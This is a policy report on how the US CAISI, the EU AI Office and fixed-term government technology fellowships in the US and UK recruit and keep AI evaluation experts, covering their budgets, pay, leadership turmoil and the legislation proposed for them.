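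CAISI has few technical staff, but many in Washington think they are among the strongest in the federal government. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. Yet the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This suggests that CAISI has found fewer vulnerabilities than AISI but doesn't prove it, because the companies write the cards and some of CAISI's tests are classified.

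Kratsios told the House science committee in July 2026 that government finds it hard to recruit anyone, especially evaluators, who could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could attract very able people "for tours of duty", and said this would take more resources. He is right that CAISI needs money, but it would also need an exemption from the normal pay scales, like the one AISI has.

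### AI Forge: research in universities

CAISI can also get research done by people it doesn't employ. In 2026 it joined two much larger agencies in planning AI Forge, a programme to link universities, frontier AI companies and government. The two agencies are the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic science in universities.

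Apadula and Levin, in *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, describe the plan for EverGlade, a consultancy that advises applicants for federal money. It covers three subjects:

- Interpretability, which tries to work out how an AI system reaches its decisions and outputs.
- Control, which covers ways of monitoring and managing AI systems so that they keep to what people intend.
- Adversarial robustness, which protects systems against manipulation and attack.

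University teams would work on these in "Project Ventures" of up to a year, worth about $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards a year. The participants would share the resulting intellectual property, preferably under open-source licences.

The agencies began with a request for information, open only to American universities and military academies. Each institution could send one response by 22 June 2026, describing its AI expertise, computing infrastructure, ties to national security bodies and experience putting technology into use. A request like this helps agencies design a programme but doesn't commit them to paying for it.

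A single large project would cost about a fifth of CAISI's annual budget, so most of the money will have to come from DARPA and the NSF. If the awards are made, CAISI would gain access to specialists it could never hire, much as AISI does through the Alignment Project. The companies' involvement could also give academics access to advanced models, which a grant alone would not. A year is short for basic research, though a doctoral student could finish a project in that time.

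### Two directors lost in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI in April 2026 and held the post for four days. The White House forced him out after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk. Transformer also attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company.

If these reports are right, CAISI lost its director because of experience that AISI treats as a qualification. The administration didn't object to everyone from a frontier company, since Christiano kept his job. But an Anthropic researcher considering a federal post now has reason to wonder how long the job would last.

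Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over CAISI. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no reason. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In August members of Congress started asking why, and in November the White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

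The halt in publication does more damage than the missing web page. Hospitals, state governments and smaller agencies can't use unpublished results, and outside researchers can't check the methods. The halt may also hurt recruitment, because researchers build their reputations largely on published work and CAISI can't make up for the loss with higher salaries.

Fall resigned in July, after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI on top of his own job, and the center still had no permanent director in early November.

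### Mythos and Fable: tests without influence

While Fall was in charge, the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models using export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. CAISI appears to have tested one of the models only days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. CAISI belongs to the department that made the decision, so this should have been an easy case for turning a test into policy.

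According to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president. They included David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and several business leaders. Lutnick seems to have had less influence, although the decision was formally his department's. Politico didn't name CAISI's director among the officials in the first discussions. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access to the models. CAISI was similarly marginal when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

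This account relies on other outlets' reporting and on unnamed sources, and Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Nobody outside government knows what CAISI's tests found, so the findings may have shaped the argument more than the list of participants suggests. Still, no official had to wait for the test results, read them or explain a decision that went against them.

### The reporting line to the White House

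In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, so the White House may have been involved since around the time of Burns's removal. On 8 November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, in which CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, while The Information cited serving ones. Some such reporting line therefore very probably exists, but its exact terms are unclear.

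Critics fear that the White House will politicise judgements about cyberattacks and biological weapons, or tone down findings to suit the AI industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, criticised the administration more broadly for treating model safety as a national security matter, which he said invites secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

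Others argue that moving CAISI closer to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to AI decision-making. The Mythos and Fable episode supports this argument. A testing body has little influence if it is absent from important meetings, however independent it is.

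AISI kept publishing after it moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, so a testing body can be close to a head of government and still publish. CAISI lost its director and its right to publish while it still reported to the Commerce Department, so distance from the president didn't protect it. The arrangement looks risky mainly because it is informal. CAISI has no permanent director to resist pressure, no law that sets out whom it answers to, and no recent published results that would let outsiders notice if the White House altered its findings. The funding argument is weaker than the one about influence because Congress decides the budget, though the president can ask for a larger one and Kratsios seems to want it.

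### What Congress could change

By December 2026, House members had made at least five proposals that would strengthen CAISI or move part of its work elsewhere.

| Proposal | Main change | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Establishes CAISI in law, inside NIST, with up to $20 million a year | Approved in committee in June; no sign of a House vote |
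| Great American AI Act | Gives CAISI $100 million a year, moves it out of NIST and has it license private auditors | A discussion draft, since split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Makes large developers submit to licensed private auditors | In committee; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act | Requires the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release | Introduced on 10 November; in committee |
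| BRIDGE AI Act | Starts a pilot scheme to recruit AI specialists to the federal cybersecurity agency | Introduced on 18 November |

H.R. 9363 has got furthest. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June with four cosponsors, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), and the science committee approved it unanimously a week later. The version before the committee, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would end some of the problems of 2026 and leave others as they are:

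- The commerce secretary would have three months to appoint a director.
- The White House would have to include the director in any process on AI policy that it convenes across agencies. The director could also send assessments straight to the National Security Council.
- CAISI could appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules on hiring and pay, and pay them as much as the vice president earns. That is well above AISI's £145,000.
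- It could exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except in countries that the law classes as foreign adversaries. The commerce secretary would report to Congress each year on gaps in its staff and on ways to fill them, including fellowships.
- Testing would stay voluntary, and CAISI would have no power to regulate. No government in the United States could use what a company tells CAISI to regulate that company.
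- The director could publish assessments but wouldn't have to, and would need a company's consent to disclose information the company had supplied.

Including Fall in the first discussions of Mythos wouldn't have obliged anyone to agree with him. The publication rule also offers less protection than it seems to, since the administration could appoint a director who prefers not to publish. The provision on experts may add the most research capacity, because 15 well-paid people would be a large addition to a staff of about 30. Obernolte proposed removing the cap of 15, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

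Writing CAISI into law would make it harder to abolish and might reassure job candidates who don't want to join a body that could disappear after the next election. But that protection would end after five years, when the law would expire.

The bill also authorises a modest $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, a third more than the $15 million CAISI has in 2026. Congress would still have to provide the money in its annual spending bills.

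Obernolte himself thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million a year. The discussion draft that he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June would have authorised that much for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. But a procedural rule stops a bill from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and CAISI's ceiling is $20 million. Two people familiar with the talks told Transformer that the rule stopped amendments before anyone formally introduced them. But Roll Call and FedScoop report that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million and then withdrew it, saying it wasn't yet possible to know the right amount. The accounts are compatible if he knew about the ceiling and wanted the committee to debate the figure anyway. The chairman,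 Brian Babin, supported a higher sum but warned against authorising CAISI in a way that would delay the bill.

More funding for CAISI has support in both parties. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million. On the right, *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in the free-market Manhattan Institute's magazine, City Journal, argued that CAISI had the right focus but too little capacity. OpenAI has also asked for more funding for the center.

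Despite this support, none of the science committee's AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped to combine the bills in time for a vote in December. Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers by early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November and will control them from then on. A larger budget may then be easier to get, though Obernolte will no longer be in the majority.

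### Moving CAISI out of NIST

Some lawmakers think CAISI is in the wrong part of the government. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding faults in the products of the country's most valuable companies. The Great American AI Act would keep CAISI in the department but take it out of NIST. Members of the science committee have also discussed the departments of Energy, State and War as alternatives. The Energy Department already does national security work and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it could ease CAISI's shortage of computing power.

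Staying in NIST also has advantages. NIST's scientists know how to design measurements that others can repeat, and companies may be more open with a standards body than with the Pentagon. H.R. 9363 leaves the choice open. It allows, but does not require, the commerce secretary to study moving CAISI within the department. In December CAISI was still formally part of NIST, whatever arrangement its officials had with the White House.

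### Private auditors in place of government testers

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced on 23 July 2026, would rely mainly on private testers. The largest developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to audits by independent verification organisations. These organisations would compete with one another and choose their own methods. The government would license them and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this approach, says competition would let testing keep up with the technology, while a fixed legal procedure would fall behind.

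Ball, a fellow at Fathom, made a related case in 2025 for his voluntary scheme of private certification. He predicted that Congress might systematically underfund a public AI body even if both parties supported it and it could hire freely. His example was the Commerce bureau that enforces chip export controls, which had too little money and outdated computer systems despite bipartisan backing. CAISI's three consecutive years at $10 million fit the prediction well. Ball also argued that private bodies could draw on philanthropic money, and that companies would share more with a neutral intermediary than with a government that might use the information against them.

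The objections concern independence, timing and access to classified information. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight would begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Even Fathom wants the government to have more tools for making companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, says that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He is probably right about tests that involve classified knowledge of weapons, but auditors could do much of the other testing.

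As under Ball's scheme, the government would still need its own experts to judge the auditors, a role the Great American AI Act would have given to CAISI. A body that judges auditors could be smaller than one that tests every model, but probably not smaller than CAISI is now.

A voluntary form of auditing has already begun. In September leading AI companies agreed with the White House to work with independent auditors, although the administration hasn't said how it will check that they do. The companies can limit what those auditors see or stop using them. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to keep using auditors, but it is still in committee. According to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was rewriting the bill that month and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't accepted her changes. Her version adds audit requirements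 for AI systems that help build their successors.

Two other bills would build the expertise elsewhere in government. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30, and the company would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed the deadline, the company could release the model. The bill goes well beyond the executive order of June 2026, under which giving the government access is voluntary and lasts up to 30 days.

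The BRIDGE AI Act would instead recruit specialists from companies and universities to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect hospitals, power grids and other essential services. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* lists the act among four bills that House Republicans introduced on 18 November. Both agencies could use some findings better than CAISI can, because the NSA has the clearances and the cybersecurity agency already works with the organisations that need protecting. But they would be seeking the same scarce specialists as CAISI, which would find it hard to compete because it has no permanent director and is not free to publish.

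## The EU AI Office: staffing a regulator

The EU AI Office, unlike AISI and CAISI, can order a company to hand over a model for testing. It belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act of 2024 against providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Roughly 40 people in Brussels supervise the most capable models, and the office has to recruit more under ordinary EU staff rules, without an exemption like AISI's.

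### Powers that need technical staff

The office can demand documents from a company under Article 91 of the Act, run its own evaluation of a model under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93 (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, 2026). It can also make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses information, access or the required measures risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico.

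The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce four dangers in particular: cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of control over the model, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks.

Checking whether companies have complied is technical work. Suppose a company submits tests showing that its model can't break into a hospital network. A lawyer can confirm that the company sent the right document, but it takes an engineer to notice that the testers gave the model too few attempts. The Office must also be able to defend the engineer's judgement in the EU's courts, where a company can contest a fine. AISI can publish a doubtful finding with a caveat, but a regulator needs much firmer evidence to take a model off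 the market.

Martino Lena argues that even with full access, the office would have to judge companies largely by their own definitions. Each provider decides what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and the law doesn't require it to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This would make companies easier to compare, but the office would still need experts to judge whether a provider's choices were good or merely convenient.

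### Who works there

The office has six units and two advisers, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. Two of the units, Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety, do most of the enforcement. The other four cover robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health and life science. The total headcount is therefore a poor measure of how many people regulate frontier AI.

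The AI Office's staff has grown steadily. In early 2024, the Commission planned for about 100 staff, 80 hired from outside and 20 transferred internally, with no additional money in the EU's long-term budget (Euronews, 2024). The office had 100 people in May 2025 and hoped to reach 140 by the end of the year (Euronews, 2025). By August 2026 it had about 145, according to a Commission official cited in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

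Staff counts for the AI Safety unit, also known as A3, range from 36 to over 40. Before the new powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). In late July 2026, Stan put the figure at 36 (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026) and tportal put it at 37. Some staff may have left, or the higher figure may include trainees and support staff. The Associated Press reported that the office was adding 38 people (*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026), but that number is so close to the unit's existing size that it probably refers to the same people.

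The best figure for technical specialists is from 2024, when the Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the office in two rounds, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Virkkunen's "most" suggests that A3 now has between 20 and 40 technical people, compared with more than 100 at AISI. Some are well known in the field. The unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, and others came from Google and AISI.

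Senior posts took much longer to fill. The AI Safety unit had no permanent head from June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and two decades of experience in digital policy, including work on mobile roaming charges, but no direct background in AI safety. He knows how the Commission works, which matters in a regulator, but he depends on his staff for technical judgement.

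The lead scientific adviser arrived later still. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty a year later. Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, took it up only as enforcement began, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. The AI Safety unit therefore had neither a permanent head nor a lead scientific adviser while it helped produce the summer 2025 code of practice on how companies can comply with the Act.

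### How the office hires

The Commission employs permanent officials, temporary agents and contract agents. Candidates for permanent posts normally have to pass an open competition, which puts them on a reserve list from which EU institutions can recruit. Temporary agents usually fill a budgeted post for a fixed term. The AI Office hires most of its technical specialists as contract agents, who are easier to add because they don't need a post in the official staffing plan.

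The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for about 40 contract agents in 2027, shows how this works:

1. Candidates had until 8 September 2026 to fill in a form and register in a database run by EPSO, the EU's recruitment office.
2. When a job becomes free, the office searches the database for the best matches.
3. It may invite those people to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Passing the test doesn't guarantee an offer.
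4. Those it hires get a one-year contract, which it can extend to six years in total.

All 40 jobs depend on the 2027 budget, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel them, so a good machine learning researcher has to apply months ahead for a one-year job that may never exist. The six-year limit allows longer service than most tours of duty in government, but the specialists who joined in 2024 will have to leave by about 2030 unless they find another kind of post.

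The Commission doesn't publish an average time to hire. In 2024, applications for technology specialists closed on 27 March and interviews were due to run from late spring to autumn, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*, so some candidates would have waited six months for an interview. Risto Uuk, head of EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, told Transformer that people had taken other jobs while they waited.

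Contract agents must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. EU rules allow exceptions for non-citizens, but using one can provoke political opposition. In 2023 the Commission chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after President Macron of France and others objected. The Commission later said it would prefer a European as the AI Office's scientific adviser.

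The office also faces pressure to balance nationalities among the 27 member states, which András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, attributes to political preference rather than a fixed rule. At least two members of the AI Office moved to AISI in 2025, and the office can't recruit British researchers in return unless they also hold an EU passport.

### One salary compared with the market

Under the rule in the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025), a contract agent in the top function group starts at grade 13 with less than five years' experience, grade 14 with five to seventeen, and grade 16 after that. A technology specialist with six years of experience would start at grade 14 under this rule. In the AI Office's own 2024 advertisement, pay also rises after five years. The pay scale that EU bodies share, given in Fusion for Energy's *Remuneration* (2025), starts grade 14 at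 €5,034 a month before allowances, or about €60,000 ($71,000) a year.

Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures, according to Transformer, so a specialist could earn at least fourteen times as much there as at the AI Office. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because few candidates have such an offer and EU staff pay little tax. Under the 2024 advertisement, someone with more than five years' experience who moved to Brussels with a partner would take home about €4,670 a month, or €6,170 if they also had two small children. The children would add about €1,500 a month, three times as much as the extra years of experience.

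AISI is a more realistic competitor. Its technical salaries start at £65,000 (about $87,000), and after tax a junior researcher may do about as well in Brussels as in London. The gap is wider for senior staff, as AISI pays up to £145,000, while a new contract agent with twenty years' experience starts at about €77,000 plus allowances. The Commission's higher pay grades are for other kinds of staff. An official at grade AD 12 earns at least €14,604 a month, according to EUR-Lex's *2025 Annual Update of the Remuneration and Pensions of the Officials* (2025), nearly three times the specialist's salary. A few well-paid temporary posts for leading researchers might therefore help more than a general pay rise.

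### Expertise from outside

The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so the AI Office does not have to employ every expert it needs. Some can come from the scientific panel, whose members the Commission selects for their technical knowledge and independence from AI providers. The Commission's 2025 call for applicants provided for up to 60 members on renewable two-year terms.

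The panel of outside scientists can send the office a "qualified alert" about a model that poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The office then decides whether to use its powers to investigate. Researchers who would never take a contract agent's job can serve on the panel while keeping their university posts. Because they have other jobs, the panel can't replace staff who test models every day.

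The Commission uses tenders for longer work. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, covering the four dangers in the code of practice, wider social risks and software for testing AI agents. Contractors can pay market salaries and hire non-Europeans, but good ones are scarce. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the office's own unit. The office would also still need its own experts to judge the contractors' work, as is the case with private auditors in the United States.

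Other EU bodies can help the AI Office. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, runs the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which studies the algorithms of large online platforms and is represented on the board that coordinates the Act's enforcement. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office. Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in 2026, before the AI Office could compel companies to provide access to their models.

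### How many people would be enough

Nearly everyone who has commented on the office's staffing thinks it has too few people. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that the compliance and safety units needed at least 200 staff between them. In the European Business Review, he noted that Virkkunen had promised 200 for the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Théophile Touzet, an AI researcher, told Dagens PS that the job would probably take more than 150.

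These are estimates, and most come from people who want strict enforcement. The right number depends on how many models the office has to examine itself and how much it can leave to contractors. The 40 planned recruits won't all join the AI Safety unit, because the call also covers the compliance unit and includes jobs for lawyers, operations staff and paralegals as well as technologists. Even if they all did, the unit would still have fewer than 80 people.

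Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but aren't competitive in AI. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology is more concerned about how the office uses the staff it has. She warned the Commission not to devote all its resources to cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks make headlines. The office has so few people that every investigation into hacking probably leaves less time for work on manipulation or fundamental rights.

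Virkkunen gave her figures in reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules after Anthropic revealed Mythos. She defended the unit by pointing to its staff's technical backgrounds, ENISA's support and the access that would soon be compulsory. The office also plans to hire 53 people, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. Some of this growth will go to new duties, because the hires would enforce the Act more centrally and manage a scheme for testing products under supervision.

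National governments may block part of the AI Office's expansion. Ministers from nine countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, oppose the Commission's plan to hire 2,500 more civil servants across all its departments, at an estimated cost of €1.4 billion over seven years, according to The Brussels Times' *Nine EU countries urge Commission to scrap plan to hire 2,500 civil servants*. They object to enlarging the administration in general, but a cap on Commission staff would make it harder for the AI Office to grow.

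### The first formal requests

The office first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to model providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Both dates are less than four weeks after the powers took effect, so the office's staff had probably prepared the questions beforehand.

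The office sent one set of requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a detailed summary of their training data or joined informal talks with it. It asked for those summaries and for an account of how the companies comply with EU copyright law. Lawyers can do much of this work, since a missing summary is easy to spot.

The other set concerned safety, and assessing the answers takes technical knowledge. It covered independent external evaluations, the monitoring of models after release, and security against physical, human and AI-related threats. Providers of models with systemic risk got more questions about their duties. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. A company might answer that it protects its model weights with strict access controls and that an outside firm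 found no serious danger. Someone at the office then has to know which attacks those controls would stop and whether to trust the outside firm's tests.

Mätzler, whose company represents model providers in dealings with regulators, thinks the office had "done its homework". His view is worth considering because he has seen the process from the companies' side, although he also sells help with compliance. The requests are good evidence that a small team can organise an inquiry across dozens of companies, but weaker evidence that it can win a technical argument with one of them.

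The office can order an evaluation under Article 92 if a company's answers are insufficient. Its staff would then have to build or commission the tests, run them on a model they didn't make, and defend the results against a company with far more researchers. Hungary has proposed going further by stationing EU safety teams inside the frontier companies, which would require even more of the specialists the office has struggled to hire.

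## US Tech Force and the UK's DSIT fellowships: fixed-term government jobs for technologists

US Tech Force and two British fellowships hire technologists for fixed terms, usually of a year or two, while the EU AI Office's technical recruits can stay for up to six years. Most of these technologists expect to go back to companies or universities. Tech Force is by far the largest of the three, with about 500 engineers working in federal agencies by November 2026, half its original goal. Most of the work is building software for government, and very few participants seem to test frontier AI or help write rules for it.

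### How a tour of duty works

In the American version, a government agency employs fellows directly on civil service salaries. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026) sets out the terms for that department, which contains CAISI. Fellows serve two years, which the department can extend to four. They are normally hired at GS-14, one grade below the top of the General Schedule. They get the usual federal benefits but have no right to another federal job afterwards, and generally have to compete for one. LawAI's *US Tech Force*, an analysis from a legal think tank, recommends letting them skip that competition, as returning Peace Corps volunteers can.

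The agency can use a hiring rule for fellowships that avoids much of the ordinary procedure, which takes about 100 days.

A DSIT fellowship can be a secondment. The expert stays employed by a university or company and works part of the week in a government department, so they do not have to resign or negotiate a civil service salary.

### Tech Force

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, launched Tech Force in December 2025, mainly to bring early-career engineers into federal agencies. OPM aimed to hire 1,000 people by the end of March 2026, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). Most recruits were to enter at federal pay grades GS-13 or GS-14, earning about $130,000 to $195,000. The top of that range is about the most AISI pays its technical staff, so low pay probably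 isn't what has held Tech Force back.

By June 2026 Tech Force had 37 company partners, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. They include OpenAI, xAI, Google and Meta, but not Anthropic. The companies provide training, nominate some of their own staff for temporary government jobs and help participants return to industry. Fortune (2025) reported that they have promised to consider former fellows for jobs, which isn't a promise to hire them.

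OPM recruits centrally. Applicants take a standard technical test, and those who pass go through a résumé review and interviews. OPM then puts the successful ones on a "shared certificate", a list from which any agency can hire, so that agencies don't each have to assess the same person. By mid-April it had circulated three lists with just over 700 names, about half of them software engineers, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. The agency that picks a candidate makes the offer, runs the background checks and pays the salary from its own budget.

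Most of the visible delay came at that stage. The figures below are OPM's own, from the April article and two later FedScoop articles, *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* and *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*.

| Date | Progress | Goal at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Applications opened | 1,000 hired by the end of March |
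| April 2026 | Just over 700 vetted candidates available to agencies | About 1,000 hired |
| May 2026 | About 200 hired, about 10 of them at work | 300 to 500 at work by the end of summer |
| June 2026 | About 60 at work | |
| November 2026 | About 500 at work | 1,000 |

Recruitment figures depend on which of these stages an official is counting. In April the Treasury's chief information officer said he had "already recruited over 100 people" from Tech Force. That same week, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, wasn't sure whether anyone had started work.

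Officials have blamed several parts of the process. The Energy Department's chief information officer said onboarding takes too long, and in May the housing department was only just starting background checks on the people it had chosen. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's approval scheme for cloud services, wrote that veterans' preference, which favours former members of the armed forces in federal hiring, had made it hard to recruit through Tech Force. He spent time on administrative leave as a result.

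LawAI had warned about the division of labour between OPM and the agencies. An older scheme, the Presidential Management Fellows, worked in a similar way, and in the ten years before it closed in 2025, about half its finalists never got a federal job. Tech Force may be doing better, with 500 people at work after lists of 700 candidates, but OPM planned further lists after April, so the real share is probably lower than 500 in 700.

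### War Force

In late June 2026 the Pentagon and OPM launched War Force, a track within Tech Force that aimed to recruit hundreds of software engineers to work with individual military units on installing frontier AI, automation and data systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon, OPM Launch War Force Initiative to Recruit Tech Talent* (2026) reports pay of $125,776 to $197,200 for a two-year term, again extendable to four. Recruits must be eligible for a Secret or Top Secret clearance.

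The Pentagon lost some 7,600 IT staff in the recent cuts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* (2026), so 500 recruits would replace about one in fifteen of them. OPM's November total doesn't separate War Force from the rest of the programme. Kupor plans more tracks for particular departments, according to Robles's *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (2026), and NASA has had one since March.

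### Earlier schemes and the cuts of 2025

The US government has recruited technologists for fixed terms since 2014, when the Obama administration set up the US Digital Service after the failed launch of HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website. Its recruits served two years and could usually renew once. The US Digital Corps later offered similar terms to people early in their careers and took on 70 fellows in 2024. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people between October 2023 and October 2024, half as many as Tech Force has already brought in.

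In 2025 the Trump administration abolished 18F, a government software team, and turned the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, named after Elon Musk's cost-cutting project. It also dismissed many probationary employees across the government and offered others incentives to leave. By June 2026 nearly 20,000 federal IT workers had left, a net loss of about 16,700 after new hires (Federal News Network, *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers*, 2026). The 500 people in Tech Force equal about 3% of that net loss. The Digital Corps survived, and in July it graduated its largest class so far (Robles, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*, 2026).

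Recent hires are the easiest federal employees to dismiss. They usually serve a probationary or trial period of one or two years, during which the agency can fire them with few procedures and they have little right of appeal. An administration that wants quick cuts therefore tends to start with its newest staff, whatever their skills. The AI surge's recruits had been in their posts for less than a year and a half when the mass firings began in early 2025. It isn't clear how many of them lost their jobs.

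Tech Force fellows may be in this position for their whole two-year term, because it can end before they gain full appeal rights. The Department of Commerce can also end an appointment early for "administrative reasons", which could cover many situations. If a government relies on fixed-term staff for AI expertise, its experts are among the people it can fire most easily. Permanent staff were also at risk in 2025, but they were harder to remove.

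### Two British fellowships

In 2025 DSIT, then Britain's science and technology department, advertised 25 part-time, year-long secondments for the third cohort of its fellowship. According to Computer Weekly's *DSIT aims to bolster expertise with year-long secondments*, eight were in AI, eight were in other technologies such as semiconductors, and the rest were split between long-term questions and public sector innovation. Applicants needed a current job and a link to a professional body such as the Royal Society or techUK.

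Alex Casson, a professor of biomedical engineering at Manchester who had held a fellowship, said he had learned how government commissions and uses academic advice, and would take that knowledge back to his university. His account suggests that one advantage of a secondment over a two-year job is that the department keeps a contact who knows how it works, without his having to give up his laboratory.

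The second scheme, the Open-Source AI Fellowship, is a 12-month placement due to begin in January 2026. Meta funded it with a $1 million grant to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. According to the UK government's *UK’s best AI engineers can apply now to build tech*, the fellows join the Incubator for AI, a DSIT team that builds software for civil servants. They use open-source models, which anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama. Suggested projects included translating sensitive documents for national security, speeding up planning decisions and helping emergency services during network failures.

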